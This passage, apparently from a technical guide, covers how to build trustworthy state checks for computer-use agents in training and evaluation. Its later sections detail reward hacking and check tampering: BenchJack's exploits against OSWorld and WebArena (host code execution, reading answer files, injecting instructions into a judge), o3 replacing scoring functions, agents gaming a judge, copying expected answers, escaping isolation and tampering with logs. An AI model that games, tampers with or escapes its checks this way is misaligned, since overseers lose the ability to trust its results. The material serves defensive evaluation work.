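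Li also shows that an agent can't always avoid duplicates by checking before it retries, because the first request may arrive after any check. Services can solve this with an idempotency key, a label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it. Offering a key on every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. An environment that penalises duplicates should give the agent a way to prevent them, or it will sometimes penalise the agent for duplicates it couldn't avoid.

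Isolating the check from the agent doesn't help with side effects, because the agent causes them without touching the check, by taking one extra action during normal use of the application. The resulting duplicate is visible only in the application's data. The run that creates it gets the same score as the correct run, so an audit that looks for exploits by testing whether they raise the score will also miss it.

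### Counting records

The simplest way to repair a test that misses duplicates is to add a count assertion, which checks how many records the agent added. For the payment task, Abrich required exactly one new request for each coworker who still owed money. For the music task, the queue had to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

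Abrich also applied them to 13 older runs by Claude and GPT models that had passed the original tests, and all 13 still passed. In one of these runs, the agent had also started playing music without being asked, which can't be detected by counting the songs in the queue.

Counting takes little code, usually one line per kind of record, and it needs no list of harmless background changes. AppWorld's guide for task authors recommends it. But the developer has to remember to add it for each task, and it covers only the records they choose to count. The check should count the records added during the attempt, because a comparison of totals could miss an agent that deletes one old request and sends one too many.

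*Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) defines the approved outcome of an action as a multiset of lasting changes, meaning a collection in which order is irrelevant but repeats count. Two identical receipts are therefore a different outcome from one, although they would be equal as sets. The task owner supplies the approved outcome, and a registered interface reports what changed. The agent may do neither, because it would then be vouching for its own work.

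### Listing forbidden changes

A developer can also list the changes that must not happen. *CFAgentBench* (Srivastava, 2026) does this for the finance departments of construction companies. Each task has separate lists of expected and forbidden changes, a pattern taken from AppWorld. In one task, the agent must record a $101,700 change to a building job and leave it pending for a manager's approval. The forbidden changes include approving it and raising the value of the customer's contract when the cost is only an internal transfer.

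In 278 of the 1,014 task descriptions, the agent must prepare a payment, a signature or a similar step and then stop for human approval. The simulated bank and payroll tools log each attempt to move money but don't carry it out. An agent that tries to make the payment fails, even if the amount and recipient are right.

Forbidden lists suit serious harms that people can foresee. They rarely reject harmless behaviour, because each entry is a specific harm. But a list covers only what its author thought of, which is the frame problem again. A developer who forbids changes to invoice 1041 may forget to protect invoice 1043 or the customer's address.

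### Comparing the whole state

The broadest remedy compares everything before and after the attempt and requires an explanation for every difference. *Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) does this for 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. It saves all the database tables at the start and end, then lists the rows the agent added, deleted or altered. Each task's author describes each expected change by its type, table, field values and number of records.

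Pysklo and colleagues add what they call a closed-world invariant. Every change must match one of the expected changes or affect only fields on an ignore list. Any other change brings the score of the task to zero:

score = clean × (number of expected changes found)

Here *clean* is 1 if the system can account for every difference and 0 otherwise. An agent that makes four of five expected changes scores 4, or 0 if it also deletes an unrelated file.

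Agent-Diff, unlike the full database match that failed on the invoice task, compares each attempt with its own starting point, so the order of the steps and the exact times need not match.

AppWorld's tests show why the level of detail matters. They check which tables changed, and the payment request table was supposed to change, so the tests missed an extra row in it. A row-by-row comparison would have listed four new requests, but it would still have had to check the number of requests to reject the fourth.

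The main difficulty is deciding which changes to ignore. Applications constantly update timestamps, assign identifiers and write logs. The problem is worse on a desktop computer, where browsers and office programs save caches, histories and lists of recent files while the agent works. Correct attempts fail if the developer ignores too little. But if the developer ignores a whole table because one field varies, an agent can change anything else in that table unnoticed. Ignoring single fields is safer, and a developer can find the ones that vary by comparing several correct attempts.

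In Srivastava's CFAgentBench, applications read the time from a clock that the test sets and derive each identifier from the record's contents, so background changes are the same in every run. This is practical with simulated applications but harder to do with commercial software.

Giving an attempt zero for any stray change also makes successes rarer. Abrich suggests a penalty instead, but has not tested one. If every attempt in a group makes stray changes, training with a penalty would reinforce the least damaging attempt, as it would with partial credit.

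A model judge that reads the whole attempt would not need the ignore list, but judges are poor at recognising side effects. Abrich cites the AgentHorizon benchmark, in which the best judge at this task, GPT-5.5, identified the type of mistake in only 24.1% of 232 runs with side effects.

### When the application misreports its own changes

Every state comparison relies on the application to record what happened. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared 34 benchmark tools with their descriptions and confirmed defects in seven. According to its description, a τ²-bench tool that adds data to a mobile phone plan works only on active lines, but a developer had disabled the code that enforced this. When the researchers tried the tool on a suspended line, it added 40 gigabytes and created a draft bill for $80.

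The description listed what the tool changes but not what it leaves unchanged, so Bellibatlu and colleagues had to write both frame conditions themselves. A builder who wants to know which changes are normal may need to run each tool and see what it changes.

In MedAgentBench, a simulated medical records system, the application returns a message that each write "executed successfully" but stores nothing. The benchmark's check accepts that message as evidence of the write. Comparing the state before and after would show no change, even after a perfect attempt. Before grading an agent on its side effects, a developer should confirm that each tool makes the changes it reports and no others.

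### The invoice check with a frame condition

The accounts application has only three tables, so a complete comparison is practical. In the new version of the check, *diff* lists every row added or deleted and every field changed. The tests for the status and the payment date stay as they were.

```
changes  = diff(start, end)
receipts = changes.added("outbox", type="receipt", invoice=1042)
receipt  = len(receipts) == 1 and same_customer(receipts[0].recipient, customer)

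explained = (changes.altered("invoices", number=1042, fields=["status", "payment_date"])
             + receipts
             + changes.added("change_log"))
nothing_else = len(changes - explained) == 0

reward = 1 if paid and dated and receipt and nothing_else else 0
```

The check allows any number of new entries in the change log, because an agent that mistypes the date and corrects it will create more entries than one that gets it right the first time. It does not allow altered or deleted entries.

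Suppose the agent clicks "send receipt" twice. The outbox now has two new rows, both receipts for invoice 1042 addressed to the right customer. Both fit the description of an expected change, so *nothing_else* is true. But *len(receipts)* is 2, so *receipt* is false and the reward is 0. If the developer had compared the set of recipients with the expected customer, as AppWorld's tests did in effect, the duplicate would have passed. The developer therefore still needs the count after adding a full comparison.

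| Attempt | Rewritten check | With the frame condition |
|---|---|---|
| Does everything correctly | Pass | Pass |
| Does everything correctly but sends the receipt twice | Fail | Fail |
| Also marks 1041 and 1043 as paid | Pass | Fail |
| Also sends a receipt to the customer of invoice 1041 | Pass | Fail |
| Also changes the amount on invoice 1042 | Pass | Fail |
| Marks 1041 as paid by mistake, then restores it | Pass | Pass |
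| Writes the status, date and receipt entry directly into the database | Pass | Pass |

The agent that restores invoice 1041 passes because its mistake leaves no trace in the final state outside the change log. That seems fair here, since the books end up right. Passing it would be wrong if the application had emailed the customer before the agent restored the invoice, but that email would appear in the outbox as an unexplained row.

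The direct write to the database still passes, because the agent forges exactly the rows the check expects and changes nothing else. A stricter comparison of the tables can't fix this while the agent can write to them.

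## Getting the same verdict every time

The invoice check now has the right conditions, but its verdict can still depend on when it runs. Suppose the accounts application queues each email, and a background process moves it to the outbox a few seconds later. A check that runs as soon as the agent stops may find an empty outbox and fail a correct attempt. It may also pass a wrong one if the agent clicked "send receipt" twice and only the first receipt has arrived. Random errors mostly slow training down, but an agent could learn to cause delays that let a wrong attempt pass.

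### What makes tests flaky

Luo, Hariri and colleagues (2014), in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests*, examined 201 fixes for flaky tests in 51 open-source projects and identified the cause in 161. Romano, Song and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Analysis of UI-based Flaky Tests*, studied 235 flaky tests of web and Android interfaces. Most of the causes have a close equivalent in state checks:

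| Cause | Tests in general, 2014 | Interface tests, 2021 | Equivalent in a state check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not waiting for something to finish | 74 | 106 | The check reads a file or database before the application has saved to it |
| Threads interfering with each other | 32 | not counted | An autosave changes the file while the check is reading it |
| Dependence on the order of tests | 19 | 12 | Emails, files or processes remain from an earlier rollout |
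| Network | 10 | 19, included under waiting | A website is slow, has changed or blocks the machine |
| Platform or screen layout | not counted | 44 | Fonts, window sizes or browser versions differ between machines |
| Clock | 5 | 1 | A booking date has passed, or midnight falls between the attempt and the check |

Romano and colleagues describe a test that created a label in a database product and then requested all labels from the server. The server had not finished storing the new label, so it returned an empty list. The early invoice check has the same problem with the outbox.

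In another project, developers reset a server between tests while requests from the previous test were still running, which caused new errors. In the invoice task, an email still queued from one rollout could likewise arrive during the next and look like a duplicate. Emptying the tables would not prevent this, so the training system should restore the whole machine, including its running processes.

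### Waiting for the right condition

Developers usually fix a waiting fault by adding a fixed pause or by making the test wait until some condition holds. Luo and colleagues found that none of the 20 fixes with a fixed pause removed the flakiness completely, while 23 of the 42 fixes with a condition did. Most of the other condition fixes had a time limit that a slow machine could exceed. One test had paused for two seconds to let a server respond. The developers replaced the pause with a call that waits for the response and made the test fail if it ran longer than three minutes.

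The condition itself needs care. If the invoice check waits until a receipt appears, it will stop waiting when the first one arrives and may miss a second. It should instead wait until the application has no unfinished jobs:

```
finished = wait_until("no pending jobs", limit="60 seconds")
app.stop()
end = copy(database)
verdict = check(start, end) if finished else "no verdict"
```

Stopping the application prevents it from changing the data during the check. Copying the data lets the builder rerun the check later on exactly the same evidence.

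### What OSWorld-Verified repaired

Many of the roughly 300 problems that XLANG Lab repaired in OSWorld came from timing or outside services. Speedtest.net had removed the option to export results as a file, which changed what the task required. Other sites had redesigned their pages, so the team changed some checks to use the page's URL instead of its HTML. For sites that blocked bots, the team used proxies or switched to a similar site, such as Ticketek in place of SeatGeek. It also lengthened booking periods from four months to eight or more and improved how checks calculate relative dates.

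Setup scripts used to send the command to open a file and move on, but they now wait until the file is open. The team also adjusted the pauses between actions for different types of cloud machine. On a new machine, LibreOffice could take a minute to open for the first time because the cloud service was still loading the disk. The team addressed this by halving the size of the disk image and adjusting the disk's speed. Google Drive temporarily blocked downloads of the task files when too many people requested them, so the team moved the files to Hugging Face.

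Waiting for the file to open fixes the cause of the failure, whereas a longer pause only makes the failure rarer and may need adjusting again on the next machine. A new field marks tasks whose environment is likely to change but doesn't prevent the change. In 2025 the team was still building simulated pages to replace some of the live websites.

Drift also affects benchmarks that don't use a graphical interface. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work. They list changes in external software as one source of defects, along with unclear instructions and weak checks. Their repairs raised scores by up to 12 points across 19 agents but hardly changed the ranking. For a later release, Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers also recalibrated the limits on time, processors and memory. They first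 ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results.

Cutting a check off from the network stops some of this drift, but it can introduce false negatives. In *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations*, Ding, Tong and colleagues (2026) reconstructed an offline check that had only the software libraries used by the reference solution. On tasks they chose because this restriction was likely to matter, the check rejected 6 of 15 code changes that the original tests had accepted. All six passed once the libraries they used were available. A simpler offline setting rejected none of the 59 accepted changes that it could have affected.

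### How a τ-bench check overwrote the agent's work

A check can also change the state it is supposed to grade. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found this fault in τ-bench, the customer service benchmark in which doing nothing passed many airline tasks. Its reward function works in four steps:

1. It computes a hash, or short fingerprint, of the database as the agent left it.
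2. It resets the database and carries out the reference solution there.
3. It computes a hash of the result and compares the two hashes.
4. It returns the verdict but never restores the agent's version of the database.

The first verdict is correct, and τ-bench's own runner uses it without reading the database again, so the fault does not affect its scores. Chen's harness, the program that ran the agents and collected their results, scored each episode separately after the session had ended. By then the database held the reference solution's result, so the function compared that result with itself. Even an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database test. Chen calls this an integration failure, with an unsafe side effect in τ-bench and an unsafe second reading of the database in the harness.

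The harness had recorded 4,320 episodes on 30 retail tasks. Chen could not regenerate them because the model provider offered no fixed random seed or permanent model versions. Instead, Chen replayed every recorded tool call on a clean database. All 33,402 tool responses matched the recorded ones exactly. The fault could not have affected the 137 episodes that had run out of steps, and the replay reproduced the original verdicts for all of them.

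After the correction, 2,883 episodes passed the database test, down from 4,194. Overall success also requires certain text in the agent's replies, and that rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. No episode changed from a fail to a pass.

| Agent | Recorded success | Corrected success | Recorded rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 98.0% | 64.4% | 1 | 3 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 97.7% | 73.1% | 2 | 1 |
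| Qwen3.8-Max | 95.9% | 71.9% | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 85.6% | 52.5% | 4 | 4 |

DeepSeek's recorded lead was too small to show that it was the best agent. After the correction, DeepSeek was 8.8 points behind Qwen3.7-Plus, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 15.6. The top two Qwen models were too close to separate. The fault had hidden real differences between agents because it let nearly everything pass.

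A training system that retried failed checks could run into the same fault. If it called this function again after a failure, the database test would pass regardless of what the agent had done.

### Five invariants and three controls

Chen tests a check with five invariants, which should hold for any task:

1. Calling the check must not change the state it grades.
2. Calling it twice must give the same verdict and leave the same state.
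3. The order in which episodes are scored must not affect their verdicts.
4. If the check crashes partway through, it must restore the state and report the error.
5. After the session ends, the environment must still hold the state the agent left, with no further actions added to the record.

Three controls with known answers test whether the verdicts are right. The check must fail an episode that accomplishes nothing, including one where the agent says the required words without making the required changes. It must pass the reference solution and accept a permitted alternative spelling of a required answer.

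The two groups find different faults, because a check that passes everything can satisfy all five invariants, and a check that corrupts the database may still give the right answer on its first call.

Chen planted faults of seven types in τ-bench's retail checks, its airline checks and a small artificial example. The eight tests detected 54 of the 57 faulty versions whose behaviour differed measurably from the original. They missed the same fault once in each set, a check that hid its own errors. Chen wrote all the faults, so the result doesn't show how many unknown faults the tests would find. Chen also couldn't apply the method to AppWorld, because an outside program couldn't reconstruct the correct final state from AppWorld's records.

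Scoring an episode twice and confirming that the agent's final state survives would each have caught the τ-bench fault. Chen recommends running both tests automatically whenever the code changes. They need neither a model nor a reference solution. The invoice check avoids the fault by working on copies of the database.

### Details that should not matter

Sometimes a verdict changes because an irrelevant detail changed what the agent did. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) studied Agent Security Bench, which tests whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in tool descriptions. In each of the 400 cases they used, the agent can choose from two ordinary tools and one supplied by an attacker.

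The benchmark stores the tools in a Python set, whose order depends on a random number called the hash seed. When the researchers repeated a run with the same seed on the same server, all 400 verdicts stayed the same. Changing only the seed altered up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, because some agents tended to choose whichever tool came first. Many of these changes cancelled out, so the overall attack success rate moved by at most 5 points.

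Sorting the tools made the order repeatable but introduced a bias. The attackers' tools had names beginning with capital letters, which Python sorts before lowercase ones. When the researchers switched from reverse order to sorted order, successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 118 to 193. Fixing a seed has a similar drawback, because it makes runs repeatable without showing how much the verdicts depend on the seed.

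The order of rows on the invoice screen could matter in the same way. If invoice 1042 is always at the top, the agent may learn to open the first invoice without reading its number. The training system should vary the order between groups of rollouts. Within a group, it should probably keep the order fixed so that luck with the layout doesn't affect which attempts score above average.

Bounite and Iklassov also found runs in which the model's server had rejected every request. The benchmark recorded 400 failed attacks, which made the agent look perfectly secure. They recommend a third verdict, "inconclusive", for runs that measured nothing.

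### Environments that change during a task

In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) deliberately change the environment to test whether agents notice when information they have already read becomes outdated. In one task, an agent books a clinic appointment, and the location changes after the agent has seen it. The change happens at the agent's next relevant request, so it comes at the same point in the task whether the agent is fast or slow.

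On 16 clinic tasks in which the location changed, Claude Opus 5 succeeded on none when it saw nothing about the change, on 2 when it was reminded to check, and on 15 when it was shown the new location before it confirmed. On ten insurance claims whose policy limit changed, it succeeded on all ten without extra help. Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on one of those claims without help and on nine when it was shown the current policy again.

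These results are meaningful only if the change happened as planned. Before any agent runs, Kadu and colleagues test the change, confirm that a scripted solution still works, and test the grader. A test that cannot run returns "monitor error", which never counts as a pass. After each run, the system checks that the run was valid before checking the outcome. If the model provider rejected a request, the researchers may replace the run from a small reserve. If the agent used up its allowed actions, the run counts as a failure.

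The researchers then corrupted saved records to see whether the system would notice. In one set of 26 corrupted records, it accepted none as clean, though it gave no verdict on two. In a second set, which another AI model designed and generated, it caught 25 of 39 corrupted records but accepted 12 as clean. It also rejected 3 of the 16 valid records in that set. The researchers dispute some of the expected answers, but the second set's results are still a reason not to rely on tests written by people who know the system.

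### Separating the check from the agent

If an agent passes a task on one run and fails on the next, either the agent or the check may have changed its behaviour. A builder can find out which in three steps:

1. Let pending work finish when the agent stops, then save a snapshot of the whole machine. Include its memory if the check reads unsaved changes.
2. Restore the snapshot several times and run the check on each copy. Any disagreement comes from the check or the machines it runs on, because the agent's work is the same. On one copy, run the check twice in case it alters the state.
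3. Return to the starting state, run the agent again several times and check each result. The additional variation comes from the agent or from the environment during the attempt.

If the third step leaves doubt about the environment, the builder can replay a recorded attempt from the starting state, as Chen did.

For a verdict V and a final state S, the variance splits in the same way:

Var(V) = E[Var(V | S)] + Var(E[V | S])

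The first term is the variance in the check's verdicts on a fixed state, and the second is the variance between states. Suppose the agent really succeeds 60% of the time and the check randomly gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time. The total variance is about 0.242, and the check contributes 0.048 of it, or about a fifth.

A few reruns can easily miss a flaky check. At a 5% flake rate, the chance of at least one disagreement in ten reruns is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. It takes 59 reruns to raise that chance to 95%. Ten identical verdicts are weak evidence that a check is reliable, since even one with a 26% flake rate would produce them about one time in twenty.

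Training pipelines often use fewer reruns than that. *CodeMidas* (2026), a method for building coding tasks, requires the starting code to fail twice and the reference solution to pass four times, each in a fresh container. If the tests wrongly failed a correct solution 5% of the time, the four runs would reveal this in only 19% of tasks. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used three reruns, which would detect the same error rate about 14% of the time.

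When many tasks share the same checking code, a builder can spread the reruns across those tasks. At a 5% flake rate, two runs on the same state disagree 9.5% of the time, so checking 100 final states twice should produce nine or ten disagreements on average. The states should include both passes and fails, since some faults affect only passes or only fails.

Well-isolated checks can be very stable. Ding and colleagues reran the tests for each of 1,929 recorded evaluations of coding agents six times, three with four processors and three with a quarter of one. Only 23 recorded verdicts disagreed with all six reruns, and seven of those disagreements disappeared on a second machine. Rebuilding the software environments changed 0.83% of the majority verdicts. None of these differences changed which agent came first or how the three versions of the system ranked. These checks graded finished code,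 so a check that depends on a running desktop may be less stable.

### When to retry, quarantine or drop a task

Luo and colleagues report that testers commonly rerun a failing test and count it as passed if any rerun passes. This can be reasonable when most of the code already works and a developer wants to know whether the latest change broke something. In training, rerunning only failures biases the reward upward, because a retry can turn a fail into a pass but never the reverse.

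Suppose a check gives the wrong verdict 5% of the time, independently on each run:

| Rule | Wrong attempts that pass | Correct attempts that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Run the check once | 5% | 5% |
| Retry failures up to twice and accept any pass | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Run every check three times and take the majority | 0.7% | 0.7% |

If a quarter of the attempts are correct, retrying only failures gives a recorded success rate of about 36%. The majority rule gives about 25%, close to the true rate. But it helps only if the errors are independent. If a website has changed its layout, for example, all three runs will probably make the same mistake. The majority rule can also make verdicts more consistent when a model judge scores identical work differently.

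When the check returns an error instead of a verdict, for example because it couldn't open the database, the training system should rerun the check on the saved final state without giving the agent another attempt. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording every retry separately, so that developers can see how many tries a pass needed.

If retries still produce no verdict, the system can exclude the attempt from training. AgentCPM-Explore does this for attempts disrupted by the environment, according to *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026). The rule should cover only problems that the agent did not cause. If marking every invoice as paid often crashes the accounts application, excluding the crashed attempts would remove the penalty for causing the crash.

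The builder should quarantine a task when its check gives different verdicts on the same final state. This means removing the task from training but keeping its snapshots and looking for the cause. Developers' suspicions are a useful guide. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study of 1,960 Java projects in which developers reran only 3.2% of automated builds, but about 68% of those gave a different result. The cause may also be in the application. Luo and colleagues found that 24% of the fixes for flaky tests changed the program being tested, and nearly all of those changes fixed a real bug.

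Dropping a task makes sense when its result depends on something the builder can't control, such as a live website with no suitable replacement, or when repairing it would take more work than making a new one. A training set with thousands of tasks can lose some of them without much harm. But because flaky tasks are not a random sample, dropping all of them may leave the agent with little practice on applications that save slowly or send messages in the background.

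## Keeping the agent away from the check and its evidence

The invoice check still passes an agent that writes the status, the payment date and the receipt entry directly into the database. To prevent this, the builder has to control what the agent can reach.

### The trust boundary

A trust boundary separates what an agent can influence from what a check relies on. To see where it runs, a builder can list everything that affects the verdict and work out what would happen if the agent could read or change each item:

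| What the verdict depends on | If the agent can read it | If the agent can change it |
|---|---|---|
| The check's code and the programs it runs | The agent can tailor its work to the gaps | The agent can make the check pass anything |
| The expected answer | The agent can copy it | The agent can replace it with its own result |
| The evidence, such as a file or database | Usually harmless, and often necessary | The agent can forge it |
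| The prompt of a model judge | The agent can write what the judge rewards | The agent can give the judge new instructions |
| The score, until the training system collects it | The agent can keep trying until the score rises | The agent can award itself full marks |

The evidence is the hardest part to protect, because the agent's job is to change it. In the invoice task, the agent must be able to change the invoices table and the outbox, but only through the application's screens.

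### Eight classes of flaw

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews known cases of reward hacking on benchmarks and sorts the underlying flaws into eight classes. This UC Berkeley group is separate from the one that built CUA-Gym. The fixes below come from the paper's 30-question checklist for benchmark designers.

| Class | What goes wrong | Main fix |
|---|---|---|
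| Isolation failure | The agent and the check share a machine or process | Run the check outside the agent's environment |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can find the reference answer in local files or online | Keep answers where the agent can't reach them |
| Remote code execution | The check runs text from the agent as program code | Parse the text as data in a fixed format |
| Prompt injection | The agent's text can pass for part of the judge's instructions | Mark where the text begins and ends, and cross-check the judge with code |
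| Weak string matching | A long answer passes because it contains the expected text | Require close matches for short answers |
| Evaluation logic gaps | Some route through the check awards points without examining the work | Send every task through the full check, and confirm that an empty attempt earns nothing |
| Trusting untrusted output | The check accepts a log, test result or score that the agent could have written | Compute the result again somewhere else |
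| Excessive permissions | The agent has administrator rights or network access that the task doesn't need | Grant only what the task needs |

Weak string matching and logic gaps are faults in a check's conditions, like those in the hurried invoice check. The other flaws concern the boundary between the agent and the check and its evidence. Some flaws do little harm alone but a lot in combination. For example, internet access matters much more when the answers are online.

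### An audit of ten benchmarks

The Berkeley researchers also built BenchJack, a system in which a coding agent attacks a benchmark to find its flaws. It works in three stages:

1. It reads the benchmark's code and maps where the agent's output enters the scoring.
2. It searches for the eight classes of flaw, with help from programs that scan code for risky patterns.
3. It builds an exploit, runs it, and revises it until the score stops rising.

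The exploit must earn a high score without doing the tasks. It must run through the benchmark's official program and may not modify the benchmark beforehand. It may use only the information and actions available to a model in a real evaluation.

BenchJack produced working exploits for all ten benchmarks in the audit, which covered programming, terminal, web and desktop work. On nine of them, the exploits achieved near-perfect scores without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on 300 of 903 tasks.

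The audit reported 219 distinct flaws, most of which affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Logic gaps and code execution flaws were numerous, but an attacker usually has to exploit them case by case. A single isolation failure could expose a whole benchmark, though these failures were rarer.

These scores show what is possible but don't measure how agents normally behave. A script replaced the model and followed a plan that BenchJack had worked out from the source code. Wang and colleagues at Berkeley did not test whether leading models would do the same in an ordinary run, and they acknowledge that models might find some of the exploits hard to create. But an agent gets far more attempts to find an exploit in training than in an evaluation.

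### What the audit found in OSWorld

OSWorld runs its evaluator functions on a host outside the agent's virtual machine, but BenchJack's exploit still got credit for all 369 tasks by combining three weaknesses.

In one task, the evaluator fetched a desktop setting from the virtual machine and ran the returned text as Python code on the host, where grading took place. An agent that controlled the text could take over the host and change the scores of the remaining tasks. Any agent that declared the 30 infeasible tasks impossible received full marks on them. In about 300 tasks, the check compared files or command output from the virtual machine, and the exploit created the minimum needed to pass.

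Some of those 300 tasks probably just have weak conditions and don't involve forgery. As with the VS Code settings file, writing a file directly can be legitimate work in one task and tampering in another, and the audit doesn't separate the two cases.

A coding agent then patched the benchmark. The evaluator now parses the desktop setting as data, so an agent can no longer use it to reach the host. The patched version also gives zero on any task whose expected value comes from the agent's own machine, because an agent could otherwise change both values being compared. This prevents the forgery but also penalises honest agents, so someone still has to move those expected values off the agent's machine.

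Another patch requires an agent to take at least three other actions before declaring a task infeasible. BenchJack satisfied this rule with three idle actions and still passed 29 tasks. The number of actions is poor evidence that the agent looked for the missing feature. As with refusal tasks, a better test would pair each infeasible task with a similar feasible one.

### What the audit found in WebArena

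WebArena kept each task's expected answer in a configuration file on the computer that ran the agent's browser. The browser could open local files, so an agent could look up the answer and submit it. For 335 of the 812 tasks, the check only compared text, so a copied answer was enough to pass.

The exploit passed all 812 tasks, but that overstates what an agent could do in a normal run, where it controls neither the website nor the model that judges some of the answers. In the audit, a stand-in website supplied the required text when the check inspected a page's contents. The auditors' stand-in model also received the calls meant for the judge and approved everything.

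WebArena inserted the agent's answer into the judge's prompt without marking where the answer began and ended, so an agent could include text that looked like grading instructions.

The patches moved the answers into separate files and stopped the browser from opening local files. They also marked the agent's text in the judge's prompt and limited its length. BenchJack then passed only 52 tasks, by submitting one long answer that contained many common short answers. Isolation can't prevent this, because the agent doesn't need access to anything. Later rounds of patching fixed the remaining exploits in both WebArena and OSWorld.

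### What agents have done in training

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest public case of an agent learning to defeat a check during training. The benchmark simulates a phone whose apps the agent operates through tool calls. Its verifier compares every change the agent makes with a known correct sequence. Code checks exact values, such as which email the agent replied to, and a language model judges flexible ones, such as the wording of a message.

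In Gaia2's search tasks, the only change the agent has to make is to send a message with the answer, so the verdict depends heavily on the judge. When Froger and colleagues used the verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill this message with increasingly complex code. In one task, it had to find the contact with whom the user had the most calendar events. It sent convoluted template commands that named nobody, and the judge accepted them. The researchers added a check of the message's style, the same for every task, and the hacking stopped in later experiments.

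The agent influenced the judge through the message, which the task had to leave open, and never touched the verifier's code. The verifier agreed with human labels on 98% of 450 attempts, and 99% of the attempts it passed were correct. Those attempts came from running various models on the benchmark, so they are weak evidence of how well the verifier stays accurate when an agent trains against it.

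OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports tampering in training. Agents in one training run increasingly searched for hidden files or evaluation code, inspected network and system settings, and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In the same review, which covered training and evaluation runs, OpenAI found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a software package had exploited an unknown vulnerability in its testing interface, copied the original package and received a high reward.

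Training a model not to exploit a task can lead it to cheat in ways that are harder to detect, according to an OpenAI finding cited in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

### What agents have done in evaluations

METR's own cases come from evaluations, in which the model receives no reward. METR takes them as evidence that models had learned to cheat in earlier training. Its main examples involve OpenAI's o3 on programming and AI research tasks. In one, o3 was supposed to write fast numerical code, but instead found and returned the correct answer, which the scoring program had already computed. In other cases, o3 changed how the scorer compared results or replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

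METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of software tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and on one of those tasks the model eventually hacked in every run. One possible reason is that the model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which made the function easier to bypass and may have drawn the model's attention to it. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used different supporting software for them.

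Instructions did little to stop o3 from reward hacking on one task METR tested. It still planned to hack in most runs when asked to solve the problem as intended or not to cheat, and in 14 of 20 attempts when the prompt described the work as helping scientists and having real consequences. Builders therefore still need to isolate the check and its evidence from the agent, even when the task description forbids cheating.

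*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that requested solution material "verbatim". The expected values then appeared in the agent's own program. In another case, an agent had to produce a hash and had seen only the beginning of it. Although the full answer had not leaked, this partial clue was enough for the agent to fake one with a made-up constant that happened to produce a matching beginning.

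In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents coordinated the attack on an unsanctioned message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, adds that they tried to trick the scorer, partly by tampering with logs.

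In a case from Scale AI, a computer-use agent had to write two financial risk reports. It opened the file of expected answers with a text-extraction tool and copied them word for word instead of doing the analysis, and the reports passed. Shi and colleagues don't say whether this happened in training or evaluation.

Both Shi and colleagues and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* warn against treating every undeserved pass as cheating. A weak check can pass an agent that made an honest mistake. To show that an agent cheated, an auditor needs evidence from the attempt itself, such as a command that opened the answer file.

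### Few cases from graphical interfaces

None of these is a confirmed case of an agent learning to tamper with a check while training on a graphical interface. Gaia2's agent used tool calls, METR's examples involve code, and the Scale agent may not have been in training.

Wang and colleagues describe several cases of reward hacking in the CUA-Gym paper, but these came from the model that wrote the reward functions, in early prototypes without the information barrier.

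The lack of public cases is weak evidence that graphical training is safe. Few groups publish detailed records of such training, and a successful forgery looks like a real success unless someone examines the attempt. For now, the risk is mostly inferred from programming agents and from audits such as BenchJack's.

### Grading on a separate machine

BenchJack's results after one round of patching show roughly how much separation helps. In Terminal-Bench, the agent has administrator rights in the container where the tests run, and a new exploit passed 228 of 241 tasks despite the patches. In FrontierSWE, a programming benchmark with the same weakness, it passed all 17. The patches for SWE-bench Pro, another programming benchmark, moved the reading of test results to a separate host, closed the network and made the test files read-only. They also made the scoring stricter. After these changes,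 the exploit passed 171 of 731 tasks, down from all 731.

The Berkeley researchers found that, across the ten benchmarks, patches held best when the evidence came from a different account, process or container than the agent's. The benchmarks also differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separation. But the pattern is what we would expect, since an agent can alter any safeguard that runs under its control.

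Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, use a separate container from the start. Their benchmark has 69 long programming tasks, and after each step a new container receives a copy of the agent's work, then builds and tests it. During development they attacked their own verifiers, and some attacks succeeded despite the separation. The verifier must run a program to test it, which brings the agent's code into the grading container. In one attack, a background process replaced the reward with a 1.

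Checks on office work have the same problem if they open a document containing macros or run a script the agent wrote. Whenever possible, the check should read the file without executing anything in it.

### Transferring only the named outputs

The grading machine can also accept only the outputs the task names, such as one spreadsheet, which leaves any planted programs or altered settings on the agent's machine. The spreadsheet's contents still come from the agent, so the check must treat them as data and recompute any result that matters.

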